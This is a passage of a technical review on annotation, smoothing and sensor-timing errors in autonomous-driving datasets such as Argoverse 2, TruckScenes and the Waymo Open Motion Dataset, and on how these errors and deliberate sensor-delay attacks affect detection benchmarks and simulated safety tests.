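Justo Miro and colleagues corrected the boxes instead of the points. Their method takes one object at a time and uses all its boxes in a sequence. For each box it estimates six numbers: two coordinates on the ground, heading, speed, rate of turn and acceleration. The size of the box stays fixed. An optimizer starts from the original boxes and searches for the values that minimize

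$$\sum_i\Big[\,m_i+1000\Big(1-\frac{n_i}{N_i}+f_i\Big)-0.0001\,r_i\Big].$$

The motion term m_i penalizes movement that a real vehicle would be unlikely to make. The method predicts each box from the previous one, assuming constant turn rate and acceleration, and m_i grows with the difference between the predicted and estimated boxes.

The middle term fits the box to the lidar points. The method first collects the N_i points near the object, from an area long enough to include displaced copies of it. It then moves each point to where the object's surface would have been at the stated moment. On a straight road, a point captured Δt late moves back by

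$$s\,\Delta t+\tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where s is the estimated speed and a the estimated acceleration. If two lidars recorded the same car 1.5 m apart, the copies coincide only when the estimated speed is right, so the points themselves help to determine it. Of the N_i points, n_i end up inside the box, and f_i measures how far the points lie from its nearest side.

The last term slightly favours boxes at a greater distance r_i from the recording vehicle. A lidar measures only the near sides of an object, and without this term the optimizer might fit the far side of the box to points from the object's near side.

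The researchers ran the method on ten sequences from each of three datasets, because correcting the full datasets would have taken too much computing time. They chose the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the highest average object speed, the ten in the small trial version of TruckScenes, and ten from their own unpublished recordings. All three datasets include a capture time for each point, without which the error is very hard to diagnose. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues report that the Ingolstadt sensors also record these times, so the method could in principle be applied to those recordings too.

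### Errors along the direction of travel

The table gives the difference between original and corrected boxes for objects moving at 3 m/s or more. Each spread is three standard deviations.

| Dataset | Average speed | Spread along the path | Spread sideways | Usual position of the original box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 11.1 m/s | 1.36 m | 0.55 m | Ahead of the object |
| TruckScenes | 13.6 m/s | 2.54 m | 1.19 m | Behind the object |
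| Unpublished recordings | 15.6 m/s | 2.17 m | 0.69 m | Behind the object |

The error along the path therefore has a standard deviation of 0.45 m in Argoverse 2 and 0.85 m in TruckScenes. Nearby objects, which usually matter most to a driving policy, had errors as large as those of distant ones.

Three patterns suggest that scan time is a cause. The errors are larger along the direction of travel than across it, they grow with speed, and their sign matches how each dataset defines its timestamp. Argoverse 2 sets the timestamp at the start of the sweep, so the lidar captures every point 0 to 100 ms after it and the boxes tend to sit too far forward. In the other two datasets, the offsets run from −50 to 50 ms and the lidars scan the side of the road with most traffic in the first half of the sweep, so the boxes tend to lag behind.

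The corrected boxes also contain more motion-compensated points than the originals, 17.5% more in Argoverse 2 and 30.5% more in TruckScenes. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the optimizer favors boxes that contain such points, so an increase would be expected even if some of the corrections were wrong. There was no independent record of the objects' true positions to check the corrections against.

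Scan time probably doesn't explain all of the error in TruckScenes. The offset is at most 50 ms, so an object at the average speed of 13.6 m/s moves no more than 0.68 m, less than one standard deviation of the measured error. Even at the largest offset, an object would need to travel at 17 m/s to be displaced by 0.85 m. The sideways spread is also large, although scan time has little effect in that direction. Some of the difference may come from ordinary annotation mistakes or from the correction itself, which uses only two boxes per second in TruckScenes, compared with ten in Argoverse 2.

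### The effect on a detection benchmark

To test whether errors of this size matter, Justo Miro and colleagues scored VoxelNeXt, a published network that detects objects in lidar data, on the Argoverse 2 validation set. They scored it once against the original boxes and once against boxes shifted at random, with the spread they had measured. With the shifted boxes, average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a composite score fell by 4.3 points, and the average position error of the detections rose from 0.46 m to 0.65 m. For comparison, when VoxelNeXt appeared in 2023, it led the previous best method, FSD, by 2.3 points of average precision and 0.3 points on the composite score.

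The experiment shows that the score is sensitive to misplaced boxes, but not that FSD was better. Nobody scored FSD on the shifted boxes, and its precision would probably have fallen too. In a similar check, Zhang and colleagues corrected reference data for scene flow, the estimated motion of each lidar point. The original Argoverse 2 procedure enlarged each box by a fixed 20 cm to include displaced points, which is too little for fast objects. When the researchers enlarged the boxes according to speed instead, errors on moving objects rose for all three methods they tested, from 7.0 to 8.9 cm for the best one, but the ranking stayed the same.

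Random shifts also imitate the real errors poorly, because the real errors tend to go in one direction. If the training and validation boxes are both too far forward, a detector can learn to place its own boxes too far forward without losing any points on the benchmark. It cannot learn a random shift, so the fall of 4.5 points may exaggerate the effect of scan time on the score. However, a constant shift that would matter in a real car could have no effect on the benchmark score.

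The size of the shifts is also uncertain for other reasons. Justo Miro and colleagues derived it from moving objects in the ten fastest sequences, and they do not say whether they applied the same shifts to parked cars in the validation set, although scan time cannot displace a parked car. They also applied the random shifts on top of any errors already in the original boxes. They call the experiment an indication and leave the decisive test, correcting a complete dataset and retraining detectors on it, to future work.

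### Overlapping boxes, blocked roads and missing objects

Scan time is one of many sources of annotation inconsistency. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) lists 18 recurring types of error in the automotive industry, including wrong class labels and poor synchronization between sensors.

Some of these errors can be detected without knowing the true positions, because they produce impossible traffic. *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared eight datasets of vehicle and pedestrian movements by counting overlapping boxes, objects whose centre left the road, and accelerations above 0.4 g. Almost no real collisions occur in these recordings, so when two vehicles' boxes overlap, at least one box is usually wrong.

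Overlap rates for vehicles were mostly below 5%, and fewer than 1% of vehicles showed harsh acceleration, though smoothing can hide jumps in a recorded track. Software-drawn boxes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset overlapped almost as rarely as hand-drawn boxes in nuScenes. INTERACTION, filmed largely from drones, had far fewer faults than either, because vehicles seldom hide one another when seen from above. But the Waymo and Lyft Level 5 datasets contained some vehicles, cyclists and even pedestrians with recorded speeds above 60 m/s (216 km/h).

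An object's box can be off the road without being misplaced. In nuScenes, many off-road objects were parked cars in places the map did not cover. In Lyft Level 5, most were false detections beside the road.

These checks would also miss much of the scan-time error. If one car follows another at 30 m/s and both boxes are 30 ms late, each box is 0.9 m too far forward, but the gap between them is correct. The boxes do not overlap, and both cars appear to drive smoothly. A low rate of impossible traffic is therefore weak evidence that the boxes are in the right place.

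Faults in the annotated map can make a recorded drive impossible to repeat. *Nocturne* (2022), a simulator that runs on Waymo recordings, treats road edges as impassable, but about 3% of the recorded vehicles crossed one because annotators had missed small gaps in the edges. Nocturne makes these vehicles replay their recorded paths. It removes another 2% that overlapped with something at the start, mainly in car parks.

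*GPUDrive* (2024), a later simulator, has the same problem with roughly 2% of its vehicles, whose destinations lie beyond car-park exits labelled as road edges. The problem also affects *SceneFactory* (2026), which penalizes a policy for approaching such an edge and ends the run if the vehicle crosses it, so a policy that correctly turns into a car park can fail. The fault comes from the real data used in these simulated tests.

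Objects may also have no box at all. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate the camera images of two street datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. The number of errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. The table gives errors as a share of the original boxes, first for all objects and then only for those at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on.

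| Dataset and criterion | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, large and clear objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, large and clear objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% includes objects that Penquitt and colleagues counted as missing but KITTI's original annotators had left unlabelled on purpose, in image regions marked "don't care". Errors on large, clear objects are probably more serious for a driving policy, since a misaligned box around a nearby pedestrian matters more than an unlabelled car in the distance.

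The new boxes changed the detectors' scores considerably. Penquitt and colleagues report that rankings remained largely stable across the datasets, but on KITTI they changed. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original boxes, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 points of average precision. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first among six. Better annotation can therefore reverse a comparison between detectors, at least when some of them have learned the conventions of the old boxes.

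The study gives another reason to distrust artificial errors. Several programs for finding faulty labels had performed well on faults that researchers introduced, but on real faults, all of them did worse than a simple method that lists a detector's most confident disagreements with the labels.

An identity switch occurs when a track jumps from one road user to another. In *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam videos with tracks made by software, reviewers checked 118 tracks by eye. One (0.9%) contained an identity switch, and two did not follow a road user at all. With so few tracks, the true switch rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 4.7%. Reviewers also watched at most 15 seconds of each track, so they could have missed switches in longer ones.

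### Inputs and reference paths

The effect of a misplaced box depends on how the test uses it. A planner that imitates a human driver usually takes its reference path from the recording car's positioning unit. That path does not depend on the lidar, so scan timing does not affect it. The planner uses the boxes of other road users only as inputs.

When a policy takes the boxes as inputs, the error in a car's apparent distance depends on its direction of travel. If boxes sit too far forward, a car ahead in the same lane seems farther away than it is, while an oncoming car seems closer. If they lag, as in TruckScenes, the reverse is true. In examples from Justo Miro and colleagues, one Argoverse 2 box matched lidar points captured 30 ms late, and one TruckScenes box matched points captured 35 ms early. At 20 m/s, the first box would be 0.6 m ahead of its object and the second 0.7 m behind. The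 apparent position of the same car could therefore shift by 1.3 m for a policy trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

Speed can also be wrong. Suppose an annotator fits one box to points captured 30 ms late and the next to points captured 80 ms late. For a car moving at 20 m/s, the second box is an extra metre ahead. If the boxes are timestamped 0.1 seconds apart, software that calculates speed from them will get 30 m/s. An identity switch can cause a larger jump.

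A typical box error in Argoverse 2, 0.45 m, is nine times the position change allowed in the Ingolstadt attack, but it affects far fewer inputs. In the linear example with weights of 0.3, moving one car's box by 0.45 m changes two inputs, the car's forward position and its distance. This moves the end of the planned path by at most 0.27 m, compared with 1.46 m for the attack. A shift that affects every car in the scene could move the path further, though the effect in a real network depends on what the network has learned. Zhang and colleagues argue that distorted lidar data can destabilize planning, but they tested only perception. The effect of box errors on a policy's resistance to attack has not been measured.

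Aboard a car, a policy gets object positions from perception software rather than annotated boxes, so annotation errors affect it only if the policy or the detector was trained on them. The lidar points, however, are distorted on every drive. In one two-second motorway scene, Zhang and colleagues saw a detector draw an overlong box, miss part of a vehicle and then lose the vehicle entirely. Correcting the points removed all three errors.

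For models that predict where other vehicles will go, the boxes provide both the input and the reference path. A constant time offset does not change the measured displacement of a vehicle at steady speed, because the start and end of its path shift by the same distance. If the vehicle brakes from 20 to 10 m/s, a 30 ms offset moves the first box forward by 0.6 m and the last by 0.3 m. The reference path is then 0.3 m too short, so a perfect prediction of the true displacement has a final displacement error (FDE) of 0.3 m.

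Box errors can also distort a planner's collision score, which depends on whether its path crosses another road user's box. Some false collisions have causes other than annotation. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports that roughly 2% of recorded human drives count as collisions and attributes this to a coarse grid in the scoring software.

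The recording car's own path is less trustworthy when no positioning unit measured it. For *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours of driving videos from the internet and used a neural network to estimate the car's path from the images. They checked the method against nuScenes and deleted failed annotations. Any remaining error is in the reference path itself, so a planner can get a poor ADE even when its path matches what the driver did.

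## Smoothing and missing data in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Software also drew the boxes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of city traffic recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo released in 2021. Researchers use it to train models of human and automated driving, and simulators such as Nocturne and GPUDrive replay it. Besides box placement, two other faults matter for adversarial tests. The recorded paths may be smoother than the real movements, and most traffic-light states are missing.

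### How Waymo made the tracks

The dataset has 103,354 clips of 20 seconds from six American cities, or 574 hours in total, with ten samples a second. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, explain that labelling so much data by hand would have cost too much. Most earlier datasets simply published the output of the perception software aboard the car, which has to work in real time and has access only to the past. Waymo processed its recordings offline instead:

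1. A detector proposes boxes in each lidar frame.
2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
3. A refinement network takes all of an object's boxes and lidar points, from the whole track, and produces a consistent series of boxes.

When the network places a box for one moment, it can therefore use frames from before and after that moment.

Waymo chose the clips by searching a much larger archive for merges, unprotected turns, close encounters and high accelerations, and put the interaction near the middle of each clip. The dataset should therefore contain more sudden manoeuvres than ordinary driving does. For forecasting research, Waymo also cut the clips into more than 530,000 overlapping scenes of about nine seconds.

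### Smoothing a sudden brake

Suppose a car at steady speed brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second and then continues at the lower speed. At ten samples a second, its log contains five samples of 8 m/s² deceleration with zeros on either side. A simple way to smooth the log is to replace each sample with the average of itself, the five samples before it and the five after it:

$$\bar a_t=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=-5}^{5}a_{t+i}.$$

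*Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) smoothed satellite positioning tracks with a similar one-second window. If a vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² for only five samples, averaging over eleven samples lowers the peak to 5 × 8 / 11, or 3.6 m/s².

| | True movement | Smoothed track |
|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration | 8.0 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| Duration of braking | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
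| Speed lost | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Gap lost by a following car in the first second | 3.0 m | 1.2 m |

The last row assumes that the following car starts at the same speed and takes a second to react. In the smoothed version, the following car has much more room left when it starts to brake. The smoothed position is never more than about 35 cm from the true one, so checking positions alone would hardly reveal the change.

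This kind of smoothing flattens brief braking more than emergency stops. A full stop from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds, longer than the averaging window, so the smoothed peak still reaches 8 m/s². Smoothing also makes braking appear to start half a second early, because the average includes later samples. If a driver reacted 0.8 seconds after a traffic light changed, the reaction time in the smoothed track would be 0.3 seconds.

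Unlike a fixed average, Waymo's refinement network may preserve some sharp movements, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in the dataset.

At a finer scale, some of the tracks look noisy. Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, extracted more than 80,000 tracks of the cars that recorded the data. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, switched sign more than once in 96 to 99% of one-second windows, which they treat as implausible. But when a car drives steadily, a speed error of a centimetre per second can flip the sign of its jerk, so a track can contain fine noise without having sharp peaks.

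Li and colleagues then applied their own smoothing to the tracks. This removed every acceleration outside the range from −8 to 5 m/s², which had made up at most 0.24% of the values in any category. Many of those values were probably errors, but smoothing would also have reduced the peak deceleration of any real stop harder than 8 m/s².

### Driverless taxis filmed from a helicopter

Checking whether the dataset matches real driving requires independent recordings of similar cars. Zhang, Chung and colleagues made such recordings in January 2023 and reported on them in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025). A helicopter with an 8K camera followed one operator's autonomous taxis, with no safety driver on board, through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler from a height of about 150 m. Software located the vehicles in each video frame, corrected for the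 helicopter's motion and converted their positions to road coordinates.

The researchers measured the error of this reference by hand. They marked 40 points along a 2.2 km stretch of road, noted the video frame in which a vehicle passed each point, and compared 60 of the resulting distances with the software's tracks. The error along the road averaged 0.28 m, with a standard deviation of 1.08 m. The sideways error had a standard deviation of 0.53 m.

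They divided each distance error by the time the vehicle took, which gave a speed error with a standard deviation of only 0.06 m/s. Most of these stretches lasted longer than 17 seconds, however, so an error lasting a tenth of a second would be averaged out. The true error in momentary speed could be considerably larger and could look like abrupt driving.

For stops and lane changes, Zhang and colleagues corrected for the measured error with a method called simulation-extrapolation. It adds more noise of the same kind, observes how the result changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Here the result is a distance T between two manoeuvres, which grows as their speeds and gaps become less alike. If T(λ) is the distance after adding λ times the original error variance, a quadratic curve through λ = 0, 1 and 2 gives

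$$\hat T(-1)=3\,T(0)-3\,T(1)+T(2).$$

With made-up distances of 1.00, 1.08 and 1.14, the corrected distance would be 0.90. The method works only if the added noise resembles the real error. The researchers added noise independently at every tenth of a second, although they describe the real errors as smooth and correlated. They could not correct the Waymo tracks this way because nobody has published an error distribution for them.

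### Queues, stops and lane changes

The discharge headway is the time between one car and the next crossing a line after a light turns green. Zhang and colleagues measured these times in Phoenix directly from video, to within about a tenth of a second. Seven driverless taxis that followed a human driver had headways clustered around two seconds. All 169 such headways in the Waymo dataset were longer. The 110 headways of one human driver behind another in Phoenix did not differ detectably from the 1,788 in the Waymo dataset.

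Because the Phoenix sample was small, the researchers also compared the human drivers in the Waymo dataset with counts that Lin and Thomas published in 2005 for three American intersections. The table gives mean headways in seconds.

| Position in the queue | Waymo dataset | Lin and Thomas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.89 | 2.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.99 | 0.16 |
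| 5 | 2.17 | 1.89 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 2.21 | 1.86 | 0.35 |

Different drivers, places and years seem more likely to explain the longer headways than the 20-second clips or smoothing. The clips should make measured headways shorter, because in a slow queue the clip ends before the later cars reach the line. Smoothing with the moving average above shifts both the car and the one in front. For a car that pulls away at 2 m/s², the shift is about 10 cm, which it covers in a few hundredths of a second once it is moving.

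For car-following, the researchers chose episodes in which a driverless car braked to a stop behind another vehicle, 38 from Phoenix and 775 from the Waymo dataset. They divided speed, relative speed and gap into 4,096 combinations and used the Waymo episodes to calculate how often each combination follows another. The average probability of a step was 0.75 for the Waymo episodes and 0.63 for the Phoenix episodes, a difference Zhang and colleagues consider inconclusive. Five of the 38 Phoenix episodes were very improbable, with a geometric mean below 0.3 per step. However, the comparison favors the Waymo episodes because the probabilities were calculated from them.

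The corrected distances support the same conclusion. On average, a Phoenix stop was 0.22 further from a Waymo stop than Waymo stops were from one another. The difference was 0.18 for lane changes, of which 13 came from Phoenix and 200 from the Waymo dataset. In a test that shuffled the distance labels 5,000 times, no shuffle matched the difference for stops, and fewer than 1% matched the difference for lane changes.

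Those figures overstate the certainty. The test treated 29,450 distances between Phoenix and Waymo stops as independent observations, although they all came from 38 Phoenix episodes. One unusual episode contributes 775 large distances. Shuffling whole episodes would have been a fairer test.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo dataset underrepresents short headways and abrupt braking. The evidence for short headways is fairly direct, though it rests on seven taxis and an older study of human drivers. The evidence for abrupt braking is weaker because a large distance shows that two stops differ, but not which car braked harder, and the paper does not compare peak decelerations.

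### Year, city, software or smoothing

Zhang and colleagues state that their comparison was not a controlled experiment. The Phoenix recordings come from one area in 2023. The Waymo clips come from several cities and predate the dataset's release in 2021, and later versions added maps and sensor data but no new drives. The operator changed its driving software in the meantime. The sensors also differ: an overhead camera recorded the Phoenix driving, while lidar and cameras on the car recorded the Waymo clips. The researchers therefore conclude only that some recent driving in Phoenix falls outside the range of behaviour in the dataset, and do not attribute the discrepancy to smoothing or any other single cause.

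New driving software could explain the taxis' headways without any smoothing, since a company that gains confidence in its cars may let them pull away sooner. The refinement network also may not have affected these cars much. A car's lidar does not detect the car itself, so its own track presumably comes from its positioning system. The network would have smoothed the tracks of the vehicles around the taxi, which would change the gaps but not the taxi's own braking.

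To isolate the effect of smoothing, researchers would have to film cars from above while the cars' own sensors record the same drive. Zhang and colleagues call for coordinated data releases of this kind.

### Missing traffic-light states

The gaps in the traffic-light data are much better established. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, examined more than 360,000 nine-second scenes with traffic lights. They found 71.7% of the signal states were unknown or missing, counting one state per lane at each moment. This is mainly because the car's cameras see the lights for its own approach but often not those for the side streets.

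Some of the recorded traffic light states are also wrong. In 15.7% of the scenes, an implausibly high share, at least one vehicle appeared to run a red light. In one scene, several cars cross the stop line at high speed while the light is recorded as red.

Yan and colleagues inferred the missing traffic-light states from how vehicles moved. If cars cross a stop line without slowing, the light is probably green, and if they brake and wait, it is probably red. The method then chooses the closest match among the combinations of green lights that the intersection allows, of which a standard crossroads has ten. It also removes green or red phases that are too short to be real. At a simulated intersection with known signals, it recovered 96 to 98% of the states. In the Waymo dataset, it filled every gap and reduced the share of scenes with apparent red-light running to 2.9%.

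The method itself causes part of that reduction. If a driver really runs a red light and no other evidence contradicts the movement, the method may label the light green. The corrected data are more plausible on average but may be missing some of the dangerous events that an adversarial test needs. Most of the apparent violations in the original data, however, are probably false.

### Traffic models trained on recordings

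Closed-loop simulators often use a traffic model trained on recordings of other road users. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), such a model can match recorded traffic overall and still respond implausibly when the tested car does something new. Expert data are usually missing for the rare cases that matter most in safety tests. If smoothing has also flattened sudden braking, the simulated traffic may be too mild. In the braking example, the tested car's gap would shrink by 1.2 m in the first second instead of 3 m, so a policy that reacts too slowly could pass.

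Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, come closest to measuring traffic that is too mild. A network predicted each car's next acceleration and how far the car might deviate from it, and the simulator then drew a random deviation. With deviations from a bell curve, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, when the real rate would imply about 70. With a distribution that makes large deviations more common, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality. In this second distribution, the probability of a deviation larger than σ standard deviations is

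$$\delta(\sigma)=\left(1+\frac{|\sigma|}{a}\right)^{1/k},$$

where a and k depend on the dataset. For the Waymo data, a is 4.11 and k is −0.23, so about 3% of accelerations deviate by more than five predicted standard deviations. The bell curve gives less than one in a million.

The comparison understates how well a bell curve could fit the data. The fitted distribution has a standard deviation of about 2, not 1, so the network seems to have predicted only half the actual spread. A wider bell curve would have come closer, although it would still have made extreme deviations too rare. The experiment also tested the choice of distribution, not the effect of smoothing. The many large deviations in the Waymo data suggest that smoothing has not removed all abrupt behaviour, unless those deviations are mostly noise.

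Traffic simulated by a learned model can also crash too often. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds for five simulated hours each, using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Three junctions had no crashes. The other two had 1 and 27, equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 a year, where the police had recorded 0.67 and 2.67 a year. The lower simulated rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single crash.

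Near misses were much more realistic. When Liu and colleagues estimated crash rates statistically from the near misses in each run, the averages fell within the margin of error of the police figures at all five junctions. When they pooled the runs, this was true at only three. The model's training data probably contained plenty of near misses but almost no crashes.

Programs that generate hostile traffic also tend to leave out the braking, but they make the traffic more aggressive. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that drivers in real crashes usually brake harder as the collision approaches, while two earlier generators mostly kept their vehicles accelerating into the tested car. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the crash sequence in real crashes, compared with 22% in the researchers' own generator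 when it could draw on examples of real crashes and 12% when it could not. The generator learned ordinary driving from nuScenes, so this is not evidence about Waymo's tracks.

### When "realistic" excludes real events

An adversarial search can produce absurd traffic, so researchers often restrict it to behaviour that counts as realistic. How well this works depends on the data and rules used to decide what is realistic. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) labels simulated behaviour as invalid if a vehicle brakes to a stop with no vehicle blocking it, no red light and no sharp turn ahead. This rule catches a common fault of traffic models, but it would also reject a driver who stops for a dog or a fallen branch, or by mistake. A tested car should be able to cope with all of these.

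The rule also depends on the traffic-light data. If the state of a red light is missing, a car that correctly stops for it appears to stop for no reason. The same set of rules marks red-light running as invalid, so a search constrained by those rules could never test how a policy handles a driver who runs a red light.

Similarity to the recordings can also be a misleading measure. A public Waymo benchmark scores simulated road users by how closely they match the company's recordings. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise makes a human driver appear to hit the edge of the road. A traffic model that avoided the edge in every run scored lower than one that did not, because the benchmark counted the false collision as correct.

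Fine-tuning can make simulated traffic milder. In examples from *RLFTSim* (2026), simulated vehicles fail to yield to pedestrians and cause rear-end crashes, and further training of the traffic model for realism removes these collisions. This is an improvement if the collisions were faults of the model. But some real drivers do fail to yield, and a test with only well-behaved traffic does not show how the driving policy under test responds to them.

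No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how smoothing affects an adversarial test. Such a study would require smoothed and unsmoothed versions of the same drives, and a traffic model trained on each. If the same driving policy failed more often in traffic generated by the model trained on unsmoothed tracks, researchers would still have to check whether the extra failures came from real braking or from sensor noise that the model had learned to reproduce.

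## Delayed sensor streams in recorded data and in simulation

Timing faults can also occur between two sensors, when software combines a camera image with a lidar sweep from a different moment. Two teams delayed sensor data on purpose to measure the damage. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested their attack, DejaVu, mainly on recordings and measured how well perception software still detected and tracked objects. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, worked in the CARLA simulator and counted collisions.

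### Pairing images with lidar sweeps

Cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and lidars complete 10 to 20 sweeps, so most images have no sweep from the same instant. Each reading carries a time stamp from its sensor's clock. The software keeps a short queue of recent readings, finds the sweep whose stamp is closest to the image's, and accepts the pair if the two stamps differ by at most a tolerance τ. It does not check whether the image and the sweep show the same scene.

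Write t for a stamp, u for the true capture time and e = t − u for the error of the stamp. For a camera C and a lidar L,

$$u_C-u_L=(t_C-t_L)-(e_C-e_L),\qquad\text{so}\qquad |u_C-u_L|\le\tau+|e_C-e_L| .$$

If the camera and lidar clocks are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel. If only the lidar's clock is wrong, the true time gap between a paired image and sweep can differ from the stamped gap by the whole error. With a tolerance of 100 ms, the software accepts an image stamped 1.00 s and a sweep stamped 1.03 s, even if the lidar captured the sweep at 0.73 s. A car at 50 km/h covers 3.75 m in the 270 ms between the two captures.

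Correct stamps can mislead too, because a sweep has one stamp but takes a tenth of a second. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, describe the arrangement at the robotaxi company Zoox. Each sweep carries the time at which it ends, and each camera fires as the laser passes its field of view. The right stamp for an image is therefore

$$T_C=T_L-0.1\,\text{s}\cdot\frac{\theta_L-\theta_C}{2\pi},$$

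where θ_L is the direction in which the sweep ends and θ_C the direction of the camera. For a camera that points a quarter turn before the end of the sweep, the image should be 25 ms older than the sweep's stamp. A pair with identical stamps would be misaligned.

*CATS-V2V* measured the effect of ignoring this in real recordings. Pairing images and sweeps by stamp alone gave an average overlap of 0.37 between an object's outlines from the two sensors, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Matching each object to the image taken closest to when the laser hit it, and moving its lidar points to the time of that image, raised the average overlap to 0.46 and the share of objects with an overlap of at least 0.7 from 12% to 28%.

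### Intended offsets, faults and deliberate delays

Some differences in capture time are part of the design. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, give the example of software that averages the objects in two camera images taken 100 ms apart and combines the result with one lidar sweep. A measure that defines alignment as all readings coming from one instant gives a misalignment of 50 ms even when this system works perfectly. Their alternative lets engineers specify the intended offsets and counts only departures from them.

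Other differences are faults. A reading can arrive late because a computer or network is busy, even if the sensors captured everything on time. Fan and colleagues recorded a 30-minute log in a busy scene to strain the system, and found camera images and lidar sweeps that were one frame (100 ms) late. Frames can also freeze, go missing or arrive in the wrong order, and clocks can drift apart. An unnoticed fault in a log affects every test that uses the log.

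To delay a sensor stream deliberately, an attacker needs access to the car's internal network. The attacker passes off old data as current without altering its content, so a check for manipulated images or lidar points doesn't detect the attack. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues point out that random delays usually behave like noise, while an attacker can choose the length and timing of a delay. In a single misaligned pair, however, a fault and an attack can look identical.

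A defence that does not rely on timestamps has to compare the content of the two streams. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to do this and tested it on seven patterns of delay. They scored it by the probability that it rates a delayed stretch of driving as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. With only one sensor delayed, it scored 0.95 on average. The paper reports an average of 0.92 for delays in both sensors, but that covers only five of the seven patterns, and the average over all seven is 0.75. When both sensors froze together, the score was only about 0.1, probably because a frozen image and a frozen sweep still match each other.

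### DejaVu on KITTI and nuScenes

In DejaVu, Shahriar and colleagues delayed the camera stream, the lidar stream, or both by up to five frames in three published networks that combine the two, without changing the networks' weights. MVXNet detects objects in KITTI, BEVFusion detects them in nuScenes, and MMF-JDT detects and tracks them in KITTI.

| Network and dataset | Objects | Delay | Score without delay | Score with delay | Loss |
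|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cars | Lidar, 1 frame | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88.5% |
| MVXNet, KITTI | Pedestrians | Lidar, 1 frame | 87.6 | 34.2 | 60.9% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Cars | Lidar, 1 frame | 88.8 | 30.5 | 65.6% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Cars | Both, 1 frame each | 88.8 | 9.6 | 89.2% |
| MMF-JDT, KITTI | Cars | Camera, 3 frames | – | – | 73% |

The first four rows give average precision. The last row gives the drop in multiple object tracking accuracy, a score that falls when the tracker misses objects, detects objects that aren't there or confuses one object with another. Camera delays barely affected MVXNet, but a delay of one camera frame lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4%.

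The duration of a frame differs between the two datasets. KITTI has about ten frames a second, so one frame lasts about 100 ms and the tracker's three frames last about 300 ms. In nuScenes, the lidar completes 20 sweeps a second, but annotators labelled only two moments a second. One frame could therefore mean 50 ms or 500 ms, and Shahriar and colleagues do not specify which. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 m in 50 ms and 6.9 m in 500 ms.

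Each frame of delay was probably 500 ms rather than 50 ms, because BEVFusion's score hardly fell any further when the lidar delay grew from one frame to five. The nuScenes benchmark accepts a detection if its centre is close enough to the true centre, and averages the results for four distance limits between 0.5 and 4 m. A car at 50 km/h would be beyond all four limits after one frame of 500 ms, whereas with 50 ms frames it would cross them gradually and the score should keep falling. If the frames were 500 ms, BEVFusion's score fell less than MVXNet's under a delay five times as long.

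### Old data or mismatched data

Much of the measured loss may have little to do with disagreement between the sensors. The detection tests compare each predicted box with the object's current position, and a network that relies on delayed lidar data predicts where the object used to be. If a box of length ℓ is displaced lengthwise by s, it overlaps the correct box by

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\ell-s}{\ell+s}.$$

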